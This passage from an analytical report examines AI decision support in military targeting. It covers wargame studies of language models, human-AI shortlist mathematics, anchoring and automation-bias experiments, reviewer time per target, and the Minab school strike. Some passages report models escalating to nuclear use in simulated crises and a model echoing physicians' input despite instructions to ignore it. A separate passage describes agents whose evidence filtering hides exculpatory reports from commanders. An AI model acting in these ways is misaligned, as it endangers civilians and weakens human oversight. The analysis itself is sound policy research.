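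*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on individual actions. When the models simulated a discussion among players, the players agreed far too easily, and telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This evidence is also old, but planners could repeat the test with newer models before using one to play the enemy, because a model that plays every kind of opponent the same way is a poor check on a plan.

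Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. A simulated leader with full authority is very different from a staff assistant, and newer models may behave differently. The effect of the deadline seems more relevant to staff work than the rate of nuclear use, because a planner who mentions a deadline in a request could get more aggressive options without knowing why.

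### Does an agent that chooses the evidence share in the judgment?

Davidovic argues that human judgment should be part of the explanation for a strike. Why a target is hit depends mostly on the intentions behind the mission and the data used to identify and assess the target. An agent that fuses data handles both. It breaks the commander's intent into smaller goals, chooses which sensors to use and which readings to rely on, and may also decide when the evidence is sufficient or when to ask a person.

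In the case of the truck, an agent's memory might contain an earlier vehicle whose colour looked wrong in the shade of trees, so the agent accepts a lower level of confidence this time. The commander sees "probable launcher" with three supporting reports. After carefully reading everything on the screen, the commander approves the strike without seeing a fourth report, from a local source who saw drainage pipes under the cover, because it ranked too low to appear.

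Davidovic compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. On this view, final human approval isn't enough when an AI agent has chosen the evidence.

One reply is that staffs have always filtered information for commanders. No general reads every intercept, and the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell must have discarded far more than they passed on. The police officer in the analogy is also human, so the analogy shows that filters matter, but not that software filters are worse. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places AI in a line of targeting technology that goes back to experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also sees a long trend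 towards automation, but concludes that the department should stop asking where the human is in the loop and ask how much control humans have over the process.

The reply rebuts the idea that commanders used to judge from complete evidence, but it is less convincing about responsibility. If a human analyst sets aside a report, an investigator can ask why, and the analyst can face consequences for a careless answer. A language model will also produce an explanation if asked, but the explanation may not describe what caused the ranking. A flaw in a shared agent also has wider effects than one analyst's bad habit, because it affects every headquarters that uses the agent. However, software can record every search and every discarded report, which no human staff has done.

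Davidovic thinks the risk probably can't be mitigated, because people could not follow an agent's work in real time and any overseer fast enough to do so would itself have to be AI. That conclusion seems too strong, because a headquarters does not need to watch every step. It could run some fixed searches with ordinary code, or require the agent to show the strongest evidence against each target. Davidovic recommends similar measures, including controls that no language model interprets, and rejects a ban on such agents as unrealistic. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, Anduril's command software, but there is no public evidence that it has a language model at its core.

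Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the greater danger is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for judgment. That could happen even with a perfectly accurate agent, so better software alone would not prevent it. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) describes filtering information and sequencing options as ways to constrain an adversary's choices. The same methods can accidentally constrain a friendly commander. Annett recommends that humans influence a decision throughout its formation instead of at a single point. In the truck example, an officer could write the rule for when the agent must stop and ask, and an analyst could regularly read a sample of the reports that ranked too low to reach the commander.

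## What changes when the machine chooses before the human

Suppose software screens a set of candidates and shows a person a shortlist, from which the person picks one. Let r be the probability that the right candidate is on the shortlist, and h the probability that the person picks it if it is there. The probability that the right candidate is chosen is then r × h. Since h is at most 1, this probability can't exceed r, however good the person's judgment is.

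In an invented example, staff know that one truck in a district carries a missile. Software shortlists five trucks, and the list includes that truck 90 percent of the time (r = 0.9). When it does, an officer picks the right truck 85 percent of the time (h = 0.85). Together they find it 76.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.85). The shortlist helps, because the software's top-ranked truck would be the right one 75 percent of the time, and an officer looking through every truck without the software would find it 70 percent of the time.

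Suppose the officer also sees the software's ranking, and anchoring (the influence of an earlier answer on a later judgment) lowers h to 0.80. The result is 0.72, which is worse than the software alone but still better than the officer alone. The break-even value of h is 0.75 / 0.9, or about 0.833, so a drop in h of less than two percentage points would eliminate the benefit.

The length of the list also affects r and h. If the list has only one truck, r falls to 0.75 and the officer has nothing to choose. If it has every truck, r is 1 and h is 0.70. A longer list raises r but usually lowers h, because the officer has more wrong trucks to choose from.

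The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is right. In targeting, there may be no launcher among the trucks, and then the right choice is to reject the whole list. So r × h is a better description of a search for something known to exist than of a decision about whether to strike at all.

### The two-lists model

In the example, h was a given number. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, derive the pair's success from how the software and the person each rank the same n items. Both rankings are noisy. The software shows only its top k items, and the person picks whichever of those is highest on their own list.

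The noise follows the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. The probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. With three candidates and φ = 1, someone gets the whole order right about 49 percent of the time and puts the best candidate first about 67 percent of the time.

Donahue and colleagues prove that when the software's and the person's rankings are independent and equally accurate, and the software shortlists two candidates, the pair always has a higher success rate than either alone. With three candidates and φ = 1, the pair succeeds 69 percent of the time, against 67 percent for each alone. This small gain comes from cases where the shortlist removes the person's mistaken first choice. Suppose A is the best candidate, the software ranks them C, A, B, and the person ranks them B, A, C.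 Each would be wrong alone, but the software shortlists only C and A, so the person picks A.

The proof pairs each such rescue with a failure. If A and C are swapped in both lists, the software ranks the right answer first, but the person picks C. There are as many failures as rescues, so the result depends on which are more likely. With independent rankings of equal accuracy and a list of two, every rescue is at least as likely as its matching failure, and some are more likely.

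The theorem on complete anchoring gives the opposite result. If the person treats the software's ranking as the truth and produces a noisy copy of it, the pair does worse than the software alone, however accurate either is and for any shortlist of two or more items. In the three-candidate case with a shortlist of two, success falls to 55 percent. The person adds no independent information but still makes random errors, and a random change to the software's top choice does more harm than good.

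That assumption is strange because it describes someone who has given up their own knowledge yet still departs from the ranking at random. An officer who always clicked on the top option would do exactly as well as the software, at 67 percent. Real people are probably only partly anchored by the ranking, and Donahue and colleagues simulated this with five candidates. The pair could still do better than either the person or the software alone if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. With strong anchoring, the best list could be a list of one, which means letting the software choose. This result is awkward for anyone who wants a human in the loop, but the model counts only whether the pair finds the best item. It leaves out legal responsibility and the person's power to refuse.

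Donahue and colleagues also find that, with three candidates and a list of two, a person and software together can be more accurate than either alone when the person is moderately more accurate than the software. If the software is the more accurate partner, this happens only in a very narrow range. So as software improves, it becomes harder to justify pairing it with a person on accuracy alone. They also point out that the two partners' rankings can be correlated without any psychological bias, because both rely on the same information. An analyst and a detection model given the same blurry drone video are likely to make some of the same mistakes, even if the analyst never sees the model's output.

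### Do shortlists help real people?

In a study by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. Players who chose from a set of actions that an AI had narrowed down did about 30 percent better than players without help, and over 2 percent better than the AI alone. The AI alone was far better than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from removing bad options, but the last 2 percent means that people added something the AI lacked. The system also adjusted how much choice it left the players, which a fixed list of options, such as five trucks, would not do.

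In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), participants labelled images from multiple-choice lists and were right more often when the lists were shorter. One version of the task added an option, "Other", for answers outside the list. A targeting screen could include the same option, but it would help only with candidates the officer could learn about from another source.

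A list can improve accuracy on average and still cause mistakes in individual cases. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count how often people who would have been right on their own go wrong because the list leaves out the correct answer. They find that systems that cause less of this harm are also less accurate overall.

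An invented medical example in *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, shows why this matters to whoever deploys the system. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. Unaided clinicians find 145 of them and clinicians with AI find 160. The AI leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed, and to miss 10 they would otherwise have found. Reviews usually follow a missed cancer, so investigators will hear about the 10 and almost never about the 25. Military investigations have the same bias if they mostly follow strikes that went wrong. If a launcher was never on the list, nobody may learn that there was anything to investigate unless it fires.

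### Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first or last

The point at which a person sees a list can also affect h. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's answer at the start, while in a human-first workflow they commit to a provisional answer and may revise it after seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two workflows with professionals doing their own jobs.

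Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, the pet healthcare company, each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's confidence in each finding alongside the image, with a red triangle wherever that confidence reached 60 percent. The other eight saw this information only after recording their own answers. The researchers treated as correct the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier, and deliberately chose many images on which those experts disagreed.

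| Measure | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings | 76% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings | 67% | 65% |
| Right on less ambiguous findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right on less ambiguous findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
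| Median time per image | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Overall accuracy was 91 percent for AI-first and 90 percent for human-first, compared with 94 percent for the AI alone. Only 7 percent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 percent. The rows that separate right from wrong AI answers are more informative. Seeing the AI first made people a little more accurate when it was right and a little less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

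The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings where the AI's confidence was close to the 60 percent threshold. The AI-first group reported 20 percent of findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, while the human-first group reported 25 and 40 percent. The AI's confidence barely differs between the two sides, so the extra increase in the AI-first group probably comes from the red triangle. The yellow boxes in the Maven Smart System presumably also depend on a threshold, and whoever sets it may influence analysts in the same way.

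Seeing the AI's findings first hardly affected how long radiologists took, but it had a mixed effect on their confidence. The AI-first group felt that the AI had made them faster and more confident. But when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent in the human-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. This looks like a sensible use of the AI, since disagreeing with it is a good reason to ask a colleague.

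The human-first group hardly used the AI. Its members changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5 percent of the answers on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were on most measures, so many of the answers they kept were wrong. Experts who decide first avoid anchoring on the AI's answer, but they may then ignore better advice.

Nineteen people is a small sample, and the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The difference between critical and non-critical findings came from an unplanned analysis. That difference would be encouraging if it held up, because it suggests that people resist an anchor when the stakes are high. But the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

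### Weaker anchoring, or none

Other studies differ on the size of the effect. Fogliato and colleagues report that their earlier experiment with lay participants detected no anchoring and no difference in performance between the two orders. They also cite a study by Green and Chen in which asking for a provisional answer produced only marginal gains, and one by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice.

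In a more recent trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points and could easily have missed one of three. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to a decision, AI-first physicians did 8.9 percentage points better. This is evidence against the idea that it is always safer for the human to decide first.

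The physicians who went first were also much more willing to revise than the radiologists. Their scores on those practical decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's view, and fell in 12. The interface may explain this, because it showed where the physician and the AI disagreed and included a critique of each diagnosis, while the radiologists saw only numbers and red triangles.

Having the physicians go first, however, caused a problem that had not arisen with the X-rays, because they pasted their own answers into the model along with the case. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent answer 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The model was anchoring on the physician's input despite instructions to ignore it. Similarly, a planner who tells an agent that a truck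 is probably a launcher and then asks for its opinion could get the same guess back and mistake it for confirmation. In principle, this is easy to fix by running the model before it has access to the person's answer and hiding the result until the person has finished.

Radiologists seem to have distrusted the AI in one breast screening study. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave the second opinion after either an AI or another human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. But final accuracy was still lower with the AI first, at 80.8 percent against 85.0, because the AI raised more false alarms at its chosen threshold than the radiologists' corrections could make up for.

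Outside medicine, *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of product reviews and found that they moved people's ratings more when people read them before the individual reviews. The reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second. This is consistent with people anchoring on AI text in particular, though choosing a product is very different from diagnosis or targeting.

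Time may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models the odds a person gives to one of two answers as the product of the prior odds, the odds from the evidence, and the odds from the AI's answer raised to a power β. β is 1 for a rational person and above 1 for an anchored one. Suppose an officer is deciding whether a truck is a launcher. The prior odds are even, the evidence favours "not a launcher" by 3 to 1, and the AI's answer favours "launcher" by 2 to 1. With β = 1, the odds of a launcher are 2 to 3 and the officer rejects the AI's label. With β = 2, the same evidence and the same label give odds of 4 to 3, and the officer accepts it.

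To test whether more time reduces anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. In some trials they secretly reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds, and 67 percent when they had 25. The task used ten facts about each student, and a target file can contain far more, so these specific times don't apply to target review. But if target reviewers also reject fewer false predictions when they have less time, a faster queue would tend to lower h even when the software and the staff stay the same.

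*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The term "anchoring" covers both. In the radiology study, changing the order altered how often people followed the AI but did little to help them tell when it was right, which they need to do to improve on its decisions. The paper compares the human-AI team with either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever performs better. Many teams fall short of that standard, even when they outperform the unaided person.

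### Evidence without a recommendation

Evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 as an alternative to both orders, makes no recommendation. The person names a hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. An officer looking at the covered truck beside the two-storey building could ask what supports "launcher", then "drainage pipe" and "decoy", and compare the answers.

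One way to build this is to calculate a weight of evidence for each observation. The weight is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 80 percent of launchers travel with an escort vehicle, but 20 percent of other trucks do. Seeing an escort then has a weight of log 4, which favours "launcher", and seeing none has a weight of log ¼, which is negative and counts against it.

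Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this on 302 lay participants who classified house prices as low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. When the model was wrong, participants who saw its prediction gave the same wrong answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who saw only evidence. When the model was right, those who saw only evidence gave a different answer more often, 24 percent of the time compared with 18 percent. The two groups took about the same time.

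Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. The researchers deliberately made it wrong on half the questions in the experiment. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right answer, the two designs would produce the same number of errors with a model that is wrong about 24 percent of the time. With a more accurate model, the plain recommendation would produce fewer errors. The evaluative design also fails when the evidence is bad. On one question the evidence pointed to the wrong price range, and every participant whose answers the researchers analysed in detail followed it.

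A later test was less favourable on accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and simulated AI help that was right 70 percent of the time. The evaluative design did not improve overall accuracy, and people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with it, compared with 28.9 with a simple recommendation. But the recommendations lowered how much evidence people required before saying yes, and adding explanations seemed to lower it further. With the evaluative design, this threshold did not differ significantly from the threshold without AI. Participants who knew more about the task did better, but their thresholds moved just as much.

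A lower threshold can be reasonable, since the unaided participants were very cautious and in some tasks a miss is worse than a false alarm. The concern in targeting is that the layout of a screen could shift a commander's standard for positive identification without anyone deciding to change it. Checking overall accuracy alone would not reveal the shift.

### From X-rays to targets

Most of these experiments are about h, because the participants could see the whole case in either order. A radiologist shown an AI's red triangles still has the full X-ray and can find something the AI missed. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes a design closer to a target list, a "first-reader" approach in which the AI analyses the images and the radiologist then reviews the candidates it identified. An officer working through a queue of nominations is in a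 similar position. Reversing the order on each nomination might improve the officer's judgment of the trucks in the queue, but it wouldn't help the officer find trucks that were never added. Evaluative AI has the same limit, since somebody has to pick out a truck before asking for evidence about it.

There are other reasons for caution in applying these experiments to military strikes. An enemy can build decoys that fool both the detection model and the analyst, which makes their errors more correlated, whereas dogs do not disguise their illnesses. A strike decision also passes through several people. If the software influences an analyst to accept a label, the next officer may see two opinions that agree and appear independent. None of the experiments had a chain like this. A chain could catch more errors because more people look, or fewer because each person assumes that someone else has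 checked.

No public experiment seems to have randomly assigned military targeting staff to AI-first and human-first workflows. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested West Point cadets on a target identification task, describes behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) recounts an older comparison at Fort Leavenworth, in which one team of eight Army officers planned a brigade operation by hand and another team of eight used software. The researchers saw no sign that the software encouraged formulaic planning. But with only one team in each condition, any difference could have come from the officers, and the study did not vary whether the human or the software went first.

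In targeting, seeing a machine's answer early probably makes some officers more likely to choose it, particularly when they are rushed and the case is ambiguous. There is no reasonable basis for estimating the size of this effect. How much harm it does depends on how good the machine is, and the public figures for Maven are too old to show how good it is now.

A command could measure much of this itself. In an exercise with known targets, it could hide the software's label in randomly chosen cases until the analyst had answered, then compare the errors in those cases with the errors in the rest. To estimate r, staff could search a random sample of the footage in which the software had flagged nothing. Lehner and Yeo also simulated a compromise, in which people work on every case first and consult the AI only when they are unsure. In their simulations, this kept the benefits of the AI and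 limited the mistakes that reviewers could blame on it, but it meant more work for the people. A headquarters that wants 1,000 decisions an hour could not do this for every target, but it could do it for targets near civilians.

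## What the final human approval can catch

An officer who approves strikes can refuse a target that shouldn't be in the queue, but can't add a launcher that the software missed. The value of the power to refuse depends on how many nominated targets are wrong and how many of those the officer recognises.

Suppose N nominations reach the officer and a share p of them are correct, so N(1 − p) are wrong. If the officer catches a share d of the wrong ones, the officer approves the remaining N(1 − p)(1 − d). In an invented example, 1,000 nominations at p = 0.95 contain 50 errors. The officer approves 10 of those errors if d = 0.8 and 35 if d = 0.3.

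An officer who refused every nomination would have a perfect d, so d alone is a poor way to judge a reviewer. Suppose the officer with d = 0.8 also refuses a tenth of the correct nominations. The officer then stops 40 errors but wrongly refuses 95 targets. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the target. Nobody can reverse a strike. Staff can look at a refused bunker again next week, but a refused launcher may fire before they review it again.

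The formula treats p and d as independent, but raising p may well lower d. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. People made more of these errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Someone who has just approved 200 correct nominations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. If an update raises p from 0.95 to 0.98 and the reviewers relax from d = 0.8 to d = 0.5, the queue contains 20 errors instead of 50, but the reviewers approve 10 errors in both cases.

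### When the officer sees only what the software saw

Even a careful officer can have a low d, the share of errors caught, if nothing on the screen reveals the mistakes. Let s be the share of errors that leave some sign in the material the officer sees, and c the chance that the officer notices the sign. Then d = s × c. With s = 0.4 and c = 0.75, d is 0.3. Sleep, training and extra time can raise c, but even an officer who notices every sign (c = 1) will approve the 30 of the 50 errors that leave none.

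The software might have mistaken a shadow on the covered truck's tarpaulin for the outline of a missile. An officer who looks at the same image may recognise the shadow. But if a database still lists the two-storey building beside the truck as a barracks five years after the soldiers left, the officer has no reason to doubt the entry, because the drone's picture shows a plain building either way.

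Extra reviewers help less than one might expect. If three people each caught 30 percent of the errors independently, all three would miss about 17 of the 50 (0.7³ is roughly 0.34). If they all read the same file and s is 0.4, they will all miss at least 30, however many reviewers are added.

Michael Santoro, a management professor, goes further in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, where he calls last-minute overrides the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors. In his example, soldiers have little to go on except a report that connects a threat with a white van. If cues such as timing and movement are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, a model can in principle use them too. He adds that if the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, one stressed operator is unlikely to do better.

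This is persuasive when the operator has no more information than the system, which is the case Santoro has in mind. But a commander may know that a ceasefire is about to start, that a friendly patrol has moved, or that a village elder has just telephoned about the van. Final approval is probably most useful for catching mistakes the system makes because it lacks such information. An operator who doesn't understand a situation can also decline to act, whereas software will do so only if someone has built in that option.

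The strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 seems to have involved both kinds of failure. US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An officer who saw only that entry would have seen a valid target. But the Office of Senator Tim Kaine's *Letter to SecDef on Minab strikes* refers to public reports that an analyst questioned the assessment as early as 2019, and says the school continued to pass revalidation.

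Three sources also told CNN that the target-development software had carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Common Dreams, citing the same CNN report, says the targets were still added to a strike list shortly before the attack. If the sources are right, officials had a sign of the error and chose not to follow it up. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September, so this account is still provisional.

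### How many minutes does a target get?

The sworn figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the Iran war works out to one target every 2.9 minutes. That would be the time someone had to think about each target only if a single person approved every strike, one after another, without sleeping, although critics sometimes treat such intervals as thinking time. With 20 reviewers working in parallel, each target could get about 58 minutes. The number of reviewers isn't public, so the table shows how the time per target changes with the number assumed.

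| Invented arrangement | Minutes available per file |
|---|---|
| One reviewer at all hours | 2.9 |
| 20 reviewers at all hours | 58 |
| 20 reviewers in two shifts of ten | 29 |
| 20 reviewers at all hours, who refuse a third of the files | 38 |
| 20 reviewers at all hours, with three reading each file | 19 each |

These are upper limits, because reviewers also attend briefings, answer questions and wait for missing information. They are also averages. A reviewer might sensibly spend two minutes on an isolated radar site and two hours on a building in a town.

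The strike rate also leaves out any work done before the war. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of possible Iranian targets (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). A database of this kind holds thousands of possible targets, according to Defense One (2026).

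A bunker on such a list may have had forty hours of study over ten years, and then two minutes of review on the night of the attack. Two minutes could be enough if someone has recently confirmed that nothing has changed. The final reviewer mostly needs to know what has changed since the last real check, so the date of the newest image may matter more than the amount of material in the file. The school at Minab had been revalidated repeatedly, but any round that relied on the same old entry added no information.

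Dynamic targets have no such history. The truck appeared this morning, and whatever checking it gets will happen today.

### West Point cadets and bad advice

Researchers were studying automation bias long before the current generation of military AI. A 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings dealt with automated aids for urgent decisions, where people are more likely to accept a recommendation without checking it. In 2012 a review by Goddard and colleagues separated errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Giving final approval to a bad nomination is an error of commission, while missing a launcher because no yellow box appeared is an error of omission.

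People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In a 2022 experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident, rather than simply falling as people learned more about AI. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

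Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds each and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had supposedly completed extensive testing or was still undergoing it.

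| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row, which adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, is the closest to d. The cadets resisted wrong advice about 92 percent of the time and the public about 82 percent. The 95 percent interval for the cadets' error rate is fairly wide, from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

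The approval formula shouldn't use 0.92, because the cadets' task differed from an officer's. The cadets had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's, which probably protected some of them from anchoring, but an officer working through a queue sees the nomination first. In the easier rounds, the picture contained everything the cadets needed to spot a mistake, so s was 1. The AI was also wrong half the time, over only ten rounds, so no cadet had a long run of good advice that could make them less careful. On the other hand, an officer may have much more than ten seconds, and colleagues to ask.

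It isn't clear why the cadets did better. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also took part three years after the public, and 72 percent of them were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. The researchers think military and AI training may explain the result but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

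The high rates of rejecting correct advice are probably overstated. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. The analysis has 516, so it appears to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem would make the rates of following wrong advice somewhat too low, since some participants were wrong from the start and the AI agreed with them.

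The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. A commander would want officers to give more weight to a tested adviser, as the cadets did, provided the description is true. Here the description had no connection with accuracy, so cadets who trusted a "tested" adviser were relying on a meaningless label. Officers who use a model without seeing its error rates are in a similar position.

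### Is the approval only a formality?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A week earlier, Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, had explained how this could happen by comparing the reviewer to Lucille Ball's character in *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, Lucy hides the unwrapped chocolates in her hat, and the supervisor sees no mistakes and orders the belt to go faster.

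Suppose 20 reviewers each take half an hour per target. Together they can review 40 an hour, but the software sends them 60, so after 12 hours 240 targets are waiting. Hill and Gerras expect people in this position to improvise. People may approve targets in bundles, accept recommendations without the required scrutiny, or change the software's settings without permission, for example so that it shows them less information or sends fewer decisions to a human. Someone who approves targets in bundles is still formally in the loop but is in effect supervising from outside it.

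Their evidence comes mainly from organisational psychology and from Israel's campaign in Gaza, where one user of the Lavender system described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but "a stamp of approval". But *What is Human in Judgment?* says that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the way the system was used reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Neither account shows how long US reviewers spent on targets in Iran.

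Hill and Gerras are writing about a future war against a strong opponent, in which the enemy helps to set the pace. A command attacking fixed sites from a prepared list has more control over the pace. It can leave 240 targets until morning and often loses little by waiting. That weakens their conclusion that weapons able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, at least for campaigns like the one in Iran. It also suggests that if reviewers there were rushed, their own commanders were probably part of the reason.

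Commanders reply that AI gives people more time for judgment. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command used to leave a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. For that reason, he favours using AI to help select targets. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Brad Cooper, who led the command during the Iran war, said in March 2026 that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

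Whether AI leaves more time for judgment depends on how the command uses the hours saved. A hypothetical team with 100 working hours a day, which spends four hours gathering data on each target and one hour reviewing it, can handle 20 targets a day. If software cuts the gathering to 15 minutes and the team stays at 20 targets, it can review each for four hours and 45 minutes. At 80 targets, each review still gets an hour. At 200, each gets 15 minutes.

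Cooper didn't say which of these happened. In the same video, he said that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, so the command clearly used some of the extra capacity to strike more targets, though it may also have added reviewers. Officials reportedly skipped re-verification for "expediency", which suggests that, at least once, time was short for a check that mattered. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. That team assesses harm and doesn't approve strikes, but without such assessments reviewers may never learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

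The commanders have shown that AI could make room for better review, and the critics have shown how that room could disappear, but neither side has published the evidence that would settle the matter. Even a count of refusals would not be enough. In the example with 1,000 nominations, an officer with d = 0.8 refuses 40 and one with d = 0.3 refuses 15. Both approve more than 95 percent of the queue, so to an outsider both could seem to be approving nominations without reviewing them.

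### A minimum time to decide

In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged Congress to ensure that a human who approves a target has enough time and information for genuine judgment. In a longer paper, the group proposes a law guaranteeing at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. The law would allow waivers for operational commanders, who would have to notify Congress, and would exempt defensive systems that can't wait.

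According to the paper, people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and their understanding improves until about seven. One of the two studies it cites measured how quickly drivers in automated cars work out where the other cars are, whereas an officer may need to know who is inside a building. The paper also describes the 2003 incident in which a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds, and the paper concludes that nobody can properly process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less, which would make five seconds too short.

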